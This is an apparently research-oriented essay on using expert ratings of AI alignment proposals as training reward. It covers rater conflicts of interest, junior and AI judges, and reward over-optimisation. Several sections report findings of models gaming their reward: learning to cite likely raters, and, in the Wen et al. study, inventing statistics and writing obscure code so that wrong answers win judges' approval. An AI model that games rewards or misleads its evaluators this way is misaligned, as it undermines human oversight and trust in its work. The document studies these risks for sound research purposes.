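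The survey cannot show whether salaries or shares affected the answers, because Anthropic did not ask comparable outsiders the same questions. Excluding employees would lose information, though. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that collecting staff views, probably by survey, is one of the best current ways to measure how much an unreleased model speeds up work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence outside the survey.

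### Reviewers whose work a paper cites

Peer review offers better measurements of self-interest. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether reviewers favour papers that cite them, using 1,314 submissions to ICML 2020 and to EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. It compares cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper, so a tendency for better papers to cite more people could not explain the result. It also adjusts for the reviewers' expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper. Most of the analysis excludes papers that a reviewer had justifiably criticised for omitting the reviewer's own work.

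At EC, being cited in a paper raised the score a reviewer gave it by an estimated 0.23 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.40. At ICML, the estimate was 0.16 points on a six-point scale, or 0.42 in a stricter analysis of only 60 papers. An extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by an average of 11%, so an extra 0.23 points would move it up about 2.5%.

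The researchers did not assign citations at random, so cited reviewers may be more lenient for some reason the adjustments missed. Still, the effect appeared at both conferences. Both hid authors' names from reviewers, so anonymity alone does not prevent it.

### Reviewers who compete with authors

Rivalry can lead raters to give lower scores. In Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and anonymously rated one another's work from 0 to 10. In one version, participants whose pictures were accepted each received a fixed payment. In the other, they shared a prize, so a reviewer could earn more by keeping a rival's picture out.

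In the competitive version of the experiment Balietti describes in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, many reviewers marked down pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own, and agreement between reviewers fell. According to ratings by 620 people who had not taken part, competition led reviewers to reject more good pictures and did not improve average creativity, although it did make the pictures more varied and innovative.

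The experiment shows that a direct incentive can make people score dishonestly. It is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among alignment researchers, who have professional reputations and are rarely paid to defeat a particular proposal. But a researcher about to publish a similar idea has some of the same incentive, and an AI system that writes hundreds of proposals may compete with many raters at once.

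### Hiding names and choosing reviewers

Authors' names can influence reviewers who have no personal stake in the work. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes this as prestige bias, a tendency to judge work from successful researchers or famous institutions more favourably.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026) cites two experiments on how authors' names affect reviewers. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues asked finance researchers to review a paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the co-author's. In Blank (1991), a randomly chosen set of submissions to the *American Economic Review* went to reviewers without the author's name. These reviewers were more critical, but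 nearly half could identify the author.

Tomkins and colleagues (2017) had papers submitted to a web search conference reviewed by some people who could see the authors' names and some who could not. Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers from famous authors and from leading universities and companies. The result for companies is especially relevant to AI developers. However, Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the study's statistical method can indicate a bias where none exists.

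Authors can also influence who reviews their papers. Schroter and colleagues (2006) compared reviewers suggested by authors with reviewers chosen by editors at ten biomedical journals. The two groups wrote reviews of similar quality, but the reviewers suggested by authors recommended publication more often. The Conversation describes worse cases, in which the suggested reviewers were accomplices of the authors, or the authors themselves using secret accounts. The Alignment Journal plans to invite at most one reviewer suggested by a paper's authors. It will also let researchers nominate themselves as reviewers, which should attract people who care about a paper but may also attract the authors' friends and rivals.

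A model in training might gain similar influence by accident. If a team's software sends each proposal to the researchers whose work it cites, the model can affect who rates a proposal by changing the citations.

### How training exploits a steady bias

Authors adapt to what they think reviewers want, even though a small bias seldom changes the outcome of one review and they rarely find out what swayed a particular reviewer. In a survey that Stelmakh and colleagues cite, more than 40% of authors said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for requesting them. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that reviewers tend to support papers that share their working assumptions, and that this makes conformity a sensible career strategy for young researchers.

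Training applies this pressure far more consistently. Many training methods limit how far a model can drift from its original behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. If outputs with and without some feature are otherwise equally good, and raters give a fixed bonus to those that have it, the outputs that maximise reward after the penalty satisfy:

odds of the feature after training = odds before × e^(bonus / β)

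Suppose 10% of a model's proposals cite the people who will rate them, and citing them adds 0.23 points to the score, as at EC. If β, the strength of the penalty, is 1, the share that cite raters rises only to 12%. It rises to 53% if β is 0.1, and to 92% if β is 0.05. The model needs no information about the raters, because the reward model will learn which names go with high scores.

Not every conflict has this effect, since training often compares a model's outputs only with one another.

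| Raters' interest | Which outputs score too high | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Their employer built the model | All of them, by about the same amount | Mostly cancels out |
| Their employer wants to release a product | Those with reassuring conclusions | The model learns to reassure |
| They want citations | Those that cite them | The model learns to cite likely raters |
| They have a competing project | Those that leave the project alone | The model learns to avoid the topic |

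Raters' general preference for their employer's model matters more in comparisons between models from different companies than when a company trains its own. Recruiting raters from rival companies can balance some of the other interests, since they are unlikely to want the same products to succeed. It does not balance raters' interest in being cited, because a model can cite everyone on the panel. A team also cannot simply penalise such citations, because people qualified to rate a proposal have often written earlier work that it should cite.

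### Disclosure, anonymity and outside raters

The easiest remedy is to have raters disclose their employers, shares, funders and competing projects before they start. A team can then compare the scores of people with and without a particular tie, though disclosure does not remove any bias. The Alignment Journal had not settled its conflict-of-interest policy when it published its plans. It has since arranged for members of its advisory board to hear complaints against editors, so that the editors do not judge their own conduct.

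Hiding which model or company produced an output should reduce favouritism towards an employer. But raters hired for a training run usually know whose model they are helping to train. To hide which outputs came from that model, the team would have to mix in outputs from other developers' models. If these made up half of each batch, the cost per useful rating would double. Raters may also recognise a company from its internal tools or favourite methods. The Alignment Journal does not attempt anonymity, since it requires authors to post a preprint under their own names.

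Even with anonymity, a rater can notice a citation, so the team could remove the reference list and replace researchers' names with neutral labels. This would make it harder for raters to check whether the proposal takes account of earlier work, but somebody else could check that separately, at extra cost.

Outside raters have no company salary to protect, but they usually have other ties to the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Outside raters also depend on the company for information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal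 data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

Outsiders may reach different conclusions from insiders. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's interests may explain the difference, or the two may have read ambiguous evidence differently.

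### What recusal does to a small pool

Recusal means raters with a conflict step aside. An organiser can replace them in a large field, but a narrow specialism may have no one left to replace them. The table starts with an invented pool of 20 specialists and adds one rule at a time, assuming ten minutes per rating.

| Who steps aside | Raters left | Hours each for 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 83 |
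| The developer's staff | 14 | 119 |
| Also others who own its shares | 12 | 139 |
| Also staff of rival developers | 8 | 208 |
| Also people whose grants come from the developer's founders | 5 | 333 |
| Also people with competing projects | 3 | 556 |

The last three raters would each have to spend more than a quarter of a working year on the task, and their personal tastes would determine the whole reward.

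Strict recusal can make an item's average rating less accurate because it leaves fewer raters. If each rater's independent error is typically one point, the average of four raters who share a bias of 0.23 points is typically wrong by 0.55 points, while the average of three unbiased raters is typically wrong by 0.58. The three unbiased raters may still be the better choice for training, because a model can learn to exploit the shared bias but not the raters' independent errors.

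If raters had to step aside whenever a proposal cited them, a model could earn higher scores by citing its harshest critics and so removing them from the panel. It makes more sense to settle who is on the panel before the model writes anything, and to reserve strict recusal for the decisions with the most at stake. A company's employees could then rate ordinary proposals, for example, but not the evidence that the company's own model is safe to release.

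### Checking the ratings for favouritism

No published study appears to have measured whether alignment researchers favour their employer's models, their funders' priorities or proposals that cite their own work. TASTE's raters came from outside Anthropic, but Baig and colleagues did not compare them with Anthropic employees. The peer-review estimates are therefore only a starting point for judging the size of these biases in alignment research.

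A team could check its own ratings for bias from conflicts of interest by having two raters score each output, one with a particular tie and one without. If the raters' independent errors are typically one point, reliably detecting an average gap of 0.23 points would take about 300 outputs. At six minutes per rating, the 600 ratings would take 60 hours and cost $9,000 at $150 an hour. The method fails if everyone in the pool has the same tie, and a gap might reflect better knowledge among the raters with the tie rather than favouritism.

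An experiment could distinguish between these explanations for citations. The team would prepare two versions of each proposal, one citing a rater's paper and the other citing an equally relevant paper by someone else, and choose at random which version that rater sees. The team could also track how often the model cites each rater during training. If those citations became more common while citations of equally relevant work by other researchers did not, the team would have reason to suspect the model was learning to flatter its raters.

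## Trials of junior and AI-assisted raters

Excluding people with conflicts of interest shrinks an already small pool of raters. A team could fill the gap with junior researchers, about 2,000 of whom finish training fellowships each year, or with AI models, which can rate a proposal in minutes at very little cost. Machine-learning conferences have a similar shortage of reviewers and have tried both.

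A team can make up for the lower accuracy of cheaper raters by using more of them. If a senior researcher's rating is typically wrong by one point and a junior's by 1.5, the average of nine juniors' ratings is as accurate as the average of four seniors' ratings. But hiring more juniors does not help if they all overlook a problem that a senior would notice.

### Junior reviewers

In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tested whether graduate students could review for ICML. They advertised mainly at five large American universities and gave 187 volunteers one unpublished paper each. Of the 134 who returned a review, 52 impressed everyone who read their review, usually including the reviewed paper's authors, and were invited to review for ICML. Only 12% of the 52 met ICML's publication and reviewing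 requirements for self-nominated reviewers.

The novices could ask a senior researcher questions and received examples of how to lead a discussion. Many of their first reviews discussed the authors instead of the paper, so the organisers asked for changes. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half the work of one meta-reviewer.

Meta-reviewers then rated the reviews from 1 to 3 without knowing which came from novices. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers' averaged 2.08. Novices also took part in more discussions. They gave papers similar scores on average, so they showed no sign of junior reviewers' reputed harshness.

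The novices had some advantages, however. They reviewed three papers each on average, compared with 5.4 for regular reviewers, and their papers matched their interests more closely. Their reviews were two-thirds longer, and Goldberg and colleagues' experiment with padded reviews showed that length alone can raise the ratings reviews receive. The novice experiment cannot separate the effects of selection, mentoring and a lighter load. It also provides little evidence about the accuracy of the novices' scores, which matter most for a reward. The organisers even removed the scores from the trial reviews before choosing whom to invite.

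The 2016 NIPS conference recruited 36% of its reviewers by asking each submission's authors to name a volunteer, and 70% of these volunteers were PhD students. Shah and colleagues found no significant difference between volunteers and invited reviewers in agreement or in most scores, though volunteers scored papers slightly lower for clarity. This is only mildly reassuring about junior raters, because two groups can have similar averages and agree equally often while both are unreliable.

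A team could also test junior raters' judgment before hiring them. MATS gave 393 applicants to its 2026 fellowship an exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction, then checked whether the results predicted which applicants mentors would rank as candidates. An applicant ranked by at least one mentor scored higher than an applicant ranked by none 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fellowship's existing score for research and technical skills did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so combining them should improve the prediction, to about 68% if they are independent and normally distributed.

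Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. But 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as highly on average as the top category, and mentors ranked only three of them. A team that recruits raters with an unsupervised test may therefore hire people who let a model do the judging. Mentors also choose people for many reasons besides taste, so the result does not show that high scorers would rate proposals as a mentor would.

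### AI models as judges of alignment proposals

TASTE is a more direct test of this for AI models, which have to predict which of two alignment proposals experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues tested models released up to August 2026. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The weakest model matched about 41%. On 92 pairs, guessing would usually match between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models, which may do better.

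Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but the other models did not improve consistently. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the probability that a model assigned to a preference by as much as 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give proposal A a 65% chance of being preferred when A comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 55%, which removes a general bias toward the first position but requires twice as many queries. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models whose answers changed most still tended to score lower, perhaps because their preferences between the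 proposals were weak.

Models also focused too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though the instructions told both researchers and models not to. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that the model had chosen based on fit with the question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

This bias would matter a lot in training, which usually compares proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same test, the model matched only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but hiding the question is easy to test on a larger one.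 If the question is hidden, a separate check could catch proposals that ignore it entirely.

One author responded to the objection that the researchers had discussed their ratings and the models had not, saying that a capable reasoning model should make better use of extra thinking time than of a simulated discussion. The published figures do not include a fair comparison with one researcher working alone, because the 53% agreement before discussion covers all pairs, including the close ones that TASTE leaves out. The figures therefore do not show that Fable 5 judges proposals better than a lone researcher, or that a lone researcher would score 77%.

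### Weak proposals that models approve

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models the narrower question of whether a proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. They turned 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR into proposals by removing the results. They called a proposal sound if reviewers had given the paper a high average soundness score, and weak if the average was low. They left out papers that had middling scores or on which reviewers disagreed widely.

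With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 74% of the weak proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved 20% of the weak proposals and 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at telling the two apart, rejected everything.

The ICLR reviewers had seen the papers' results, but the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, assigning one researcher to each proposal. The models approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so the reviewers' extra information does not explain the models' leniency.

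The researchers and the models can also be compared on these 327 proposals, with the ICLR reviewers' verdicts as the standard. The researchers' figures in the table are calculated from the models' results under the two sets of labels.

| Judge | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 8% | 58% | 50 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary prompt | 46% | 83% | 38 points |
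| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 65% | 84% | 18 points |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 16% | 27% | 11 points |

The difference between the two approval rates shows how well a judge separates sound proposals from weak ones. The researchers had the largest difference, followed by Sonnet 4.6. For training, this difference matters more than leniency, which largely cancels out when training compares proposals with one another. However, the only standard for soundness here is other reviewers' opinion, and several of the models were already old when Ho and colleagues tested them.

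Models did detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler flaws remained a problem even for an AI evaluator that searched for earlier related papers, which approved 66% of the weak proposals at its most balanced setting.

Models seem to come closer to experts when they judge finished papers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with experts paid to assess 45 papers, mainly in economics and social science, for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. After an adjustment for the noise in one person's ratings, the correlation was 0.44 between the model and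 an expert and 0.43 between two experts. Both figures are imprecise, and a chart in the paper gives 0.38 for pairs of experts.

GPT-5 Pro gave an average overall rating of 81 out of 100, compared with 74 from the experts, and avoided the ends of the scale. Using a narrower range does not in itself change the order of the papers, but it puts their ratings closer together, so noise can more easily change the order. The model may also have seen the papers, or discussions of them, in its training data, which would not help it with a new proposal. The result shows only agreement with experts, not accuracy.

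### AI assistance for human reviewers

Two conferences have tried AI assistance on a large scale while leaving the scores to people. At AAAI's 2026 conference, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received a clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in stages, ran code to check its mathematics, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in under a day for less than $1 per paper.

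Authors, reviewers and the people overseeing them rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, in 5,834 questionnaires that each covered one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews exaggerated minor problems more, contained more technical errors of their own and made more unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

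The survey mainly measured satisfaction. Responding was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than reviewers did, perhaps because the AI reviews had no scores and so could not recommend rejection. Among reviewers and those overseeing them, 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would struggle to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught.

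Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert 783 errors, one at a time, into papers from the previous year's conference, and checked whether the AI reviews mentioned them. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. This test is better evidence of accuracy than the survey, but it did not count false alarms. Language models also wrote the errors and decided whether a review had found them, so the test may leave out mistakes that models find hard to recognise.

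In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe how ICLR used AI to improve human reviews for its 2025 conference. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for private feedback. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages they seemed to have missed and flagged rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group over a similar period.

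Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came from reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result reflects the effect of accepting the advice, not the average effect of offering it. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, which may have made them look better.

The feedback made no significant difference to average scores or to the share of papers accepted. For a team training a model, such feedback would therefore improve the written comments more than the ratings. It might improve ratings more if it corrected misreadings like those in TASTE, but the ICLR system rarely pointed these out because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the mistake.

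Neither trial tested whether reviewers' judgments became more correct. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to evaluate a paper alone, with a language model, or with a language model and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which method the reviewers used. This will measure quality more fairly than a survey, although the chairs may also prefer longer reviews. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes another study, which will compare the factual accuracy and usefulness of AI-written reviews. Neither of these two studies appears to have published results yet.

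### Automation bias and shared blind spots

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice without checking it enough. A rater may accept a false criticism from an AI report, or stop looking for flaws because the report seems thorough. At AAAI, only 14% of the reviewers and those overseeing them said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. That doesn't rule out automation bias, since people may not notice what influenced them, and someone who searches less carefully because of the report may not realize what they missed. Reviewers in the medical-school experiment described earlier often changed their scores after seeing only invented scores.

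An AI assistant may also share the blind spots of the AI system that wrote the proposal. Many AI systems criticise and revise their own drafts, so flaws they can recognise are less likely to remain in the final version. A similar model will probably miss the flaws that do remain.

A hypothetical example shows how the two problems combine. Three raters each have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, or 20% if they first read an AI report that doesn't mention it. If the report mentions the flaw, the raters always confirm it.

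| | Chance of catching the flaw if the AI finds 60% of such flaws | Chance if the AI finds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters without AI | 78% | 78% |
| Raters read the AI report first | 80% | 54% |
| Raters read it after recording their own views | 91% | 81% |

Reading an AI assistant's report before reviewing the work barely helps if the assistant is good, and does harm if it tends to miss the same problems as the author. Reading the report afterwards helps in both cases. The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that they do not anchor on it. The drawback is that reviewers may spend time finding problems that the AI report already lists.

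In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML to see whether AI-assisted reviews treat AI-assisted papers differently. They initially saw an apparent systematic effect, but such a pattern can arise without shared blind spots. If AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards all weak papers, and weak papers are more often AI-assisted, the reviews will seem to favour AI-assisted papers even if they treat equally good papers alike.

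A team could have another company's model write the reports, but this may not be enough because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. The team could also plant flaws that human researchers found in earlier AI-written proposals and measure how many the assistant catches. Planting flaws invented by a language model instead would make the assistant look better than it is.

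### Dividing the work

A natural division of labour is for AI to check facts and code, juniors to screen out weak proposals, and senior researchers to judge importance. The evidence is strongest for the AI's part. Models are relatively good at finding technical errors, and a rater can often quickly confirm a specific criticism, such as a missing baseline. For the same reasons, the Alignment Journal's editors will initially use AI to look for mistakes that they can check themselves before sending a paper to reviewers. The Unjournal encourages evaluators to use AI for extensive checks but discourages using it for overall ratings.

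Screening is riskier because nobody normally rechecks what the screen rejects. Suppose a model writes 200 weak proposals and 100 sound ones, and the screen works at the rates in the comparison of researchers and models above.

| Screen | Proposals left for senior researchers | Sound proposals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Models, ordinary prompt | 214 | 16 |
| Models, strict prompt | 58 | 73 |
| Researchers | 74 | 42 |

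The lenient AI screen saves senior researchers less than a third of their reading, and the strict one discards most of the sound proposals. The human screen saves almost as much reading as the strict AI screen and keeps more than twice as many sound proposals. But Ho and colleagues recruited researchers with expertise in each proposal's area, and junior raters might do worse.

In training, unlike at a conference, a rejected proposal still receives a reward, usually a low one, so the model learns from the screeners' decisions as well as the senior researchers'. With the human screen in this example, the screeners would determine the reward for 226 of the 300 proposals. If the screeners disliked unfamiliar ideas, the model would learn to avoid them, and fewer such ideas would reach the senior researchers as training went on.

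AI reviews handled novelty and significance poorly at AAAI, so it is reasonable to leave judgments of importance to senior researchers, but none of these trials showed that seniors judge importance more accurately than juniors. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed about how much weight to give importance. A team could have both groups independently rate a random sample of proposals, including those the screen rejected. Senior ratings of 30 proposals would take three hours at TASTE's pace. If juniors consistently scored one kind of proposal higher than seniors did, such as those with long lists of deliverables, the team could correct for the difference or send that kind directly to senior researchers. The team would have to carry out some of the disputed proposals to find out which group was right.

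## Training experiments that use expert judgments as reward

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on alignment researchers' ratings of its work. The closest is Ye and Benton's study, in which a language model acted as the expert. Of two other relevant experiments, one measured how often trained models fooled human judges, and the other trained models on two researchers' own ratings of research ideas.

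### A stronger model in the expert's place

In Ye and Benton's alignment experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the experiment plans and served as the cheap grader, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. Each plan had to describe an experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Opus wrote a report on the plan's strengths and weaknesses, then scored it from 0 to 100. A score of 0 meant the plan was at the level of an uninformed outsider, 50 a median alignment researcher, and 100 a world-class researcher.

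Training directly on about 100,000 of Opus's scores raised the average score by 18 points. With further training the model's outputs lost their variety, so Ye and Benton stopped the run by hand and treated the score it had reached as the maximum. They then judged cheaper methods by the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the 18-point gain that each method achieved.

| Source of the reward | Gap recovered | Expert ratings used |
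|---|---|---|
| Opus's own scores | 100% by definition | About 100,000 |
| Weak grader, uncorrected | 39% | Only those needed to decide when to stop |
| Weak grader with rubrics based on Opus's feedback | About 35% | About 3,000 |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on Opus's written feedback | 100% | About 10,000 |

Training with the uncorrected weak grader raised the score by about 7 points before over-optimisation began. Ye and Benton first tried to improve on this by changing the grader's instructions. Opus compared its reports on ten plans with the weak grader's and wrote a rubric meant to bring the two closer. Ye and Benton produced ten such rubrics, tested them on 960 plans that Opus had scored, and averaged the grades from the best three. They produced new rubrics whenever a regular check showed that Opus's average score had fallen by more than one standard deviation. After three rounds, the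 model had done no better than with the uncorrected grader, and it had barely improved after the first round. Choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation had used most of the expert ratings.

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. Ye and Benton first trained it to reproduce Opus's complete reports and scores on 3,000 plans from the untrained model. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Opus assessed 1,500 plans from the partly trained model, and they trained the grader on those assessments too before continuing reinforcement learning. This closed the whole gap, as did a version with twice as many reports.

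### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton ran the same kind of experiment on short stories, with the small open model Qwen3-8B as the writer and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. They also trained a grader on Opus's scores without the written feedback. It learned from 20,000 stories at the start and 10,000 more in each round, but the writer over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. Each update restored the grader's agreement with Opus, but the agreement then collapsed again. A grader trained on full reports on the same number of stories was much more robust and recovered the whole gap.

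In a smaller version of the story experiment, a grader that learned only from Opus's comments recovered about 80% of the gap, as did one that learned from both comments and scores. If human comments work the same way, it matters more that experts explain their ratings than that they get the exact numbers right. But if an expert needs an hour to write a report as detailed as Opus's, 10,000 reports would take as long as 100,000 six-minute ratings.

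The feedback also has to be recent. Ye and Benton used the grader from each round of the story experiment to train a new writer from scratch. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap. The first-round grader, which had been trained only on stories by the untrained model, did not, presumably because it had never learned about the faults that appear during the writer's training.

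One way to test a grader before using it is to check how well its scores correlate with the expert's. Among graders built in similar ways, those with higher correlations tended to work better. However, measuring the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert ratings, and the correlation fell as training went on. Ye and Benton also tried to predict from the two sets of scores whether the next training step would help. Their predictions were overwhelmingly positive, even while the expert's scores were falling.

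### What a simulated expert leaves out

Repeated gradings by Opus 4.1 agree far more often than alignment researchers agree with one another. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100. With that much noise, two gradings would rank a 60-point story and a 70-point story in the same order about 89% of the time. In TASTE, two researchers agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion, though many of those pairs were close in quality.

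Less consistent ratings would probably reduce the savings. Suppose one of Opus's scores has a reliability of 0.8 and one researcher's rating has a reliability of 0.1, roughly what TASTE implies. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 36 researchers' ratings would then be as reliable as one Opus score. Opus's scores also reflect a single taste, so the experiment could not show what a grader learns from experts from rival schools of thought.

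Opus also measured the 18-point improvement, so it shows only that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus rates more highly. Nobody carried out the experiments in the plans. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The differences between methods were larger than the differences between runs, but the result for alignment research comes from only a few runs with one pair of models.

### The measured course of over-optimisation

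The rise and fall in the expert's score follows a regular curve, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured at OpenAI using GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained language models to maximize the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold score.

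They expressed the gold score in terms of d, the square root of a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. For reinforcement learning they found:

change in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much training helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36 points, and the gain is back to zero at d = 7.4. Larger reward models had about the same α but a lower β. If β fell to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move to d = 4.5 and the gain would be 1.79 points, about a third higher.

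A similar formula described the results of generating many outputs and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues worked it out from selections among up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues proved that random errors in the reward model, if normally distributed and independent of true quality, would make the gold score rise less than expected, not fall. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error, such as overvaluing some feature that a model can easily produce.

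Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. Today's reward models may need fewer comparisons because they start from far more capable language models. Experts' labels could raise the number needed, though, because they are not perfectly consistent, as the gold model's were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so a team cannot use their curves to calculate how many ratings it needs.

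The common precaution of penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour did not remove the problem. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that some newer methods, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, also over-optimise along much the same curve.

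### Training that misled human judges

These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined the gap between human judgments and the truth, using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

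For the question task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks the students tended to run.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in judges' approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
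| Wrong outputs approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

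Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models had no access to the passages. A model trained under these conditions can learn only to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training using the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

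The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, but the exploitation did not return, so missing information does not fully explain it. The software had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in the programming experiment.

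Wen and colleagues defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check long documents either.

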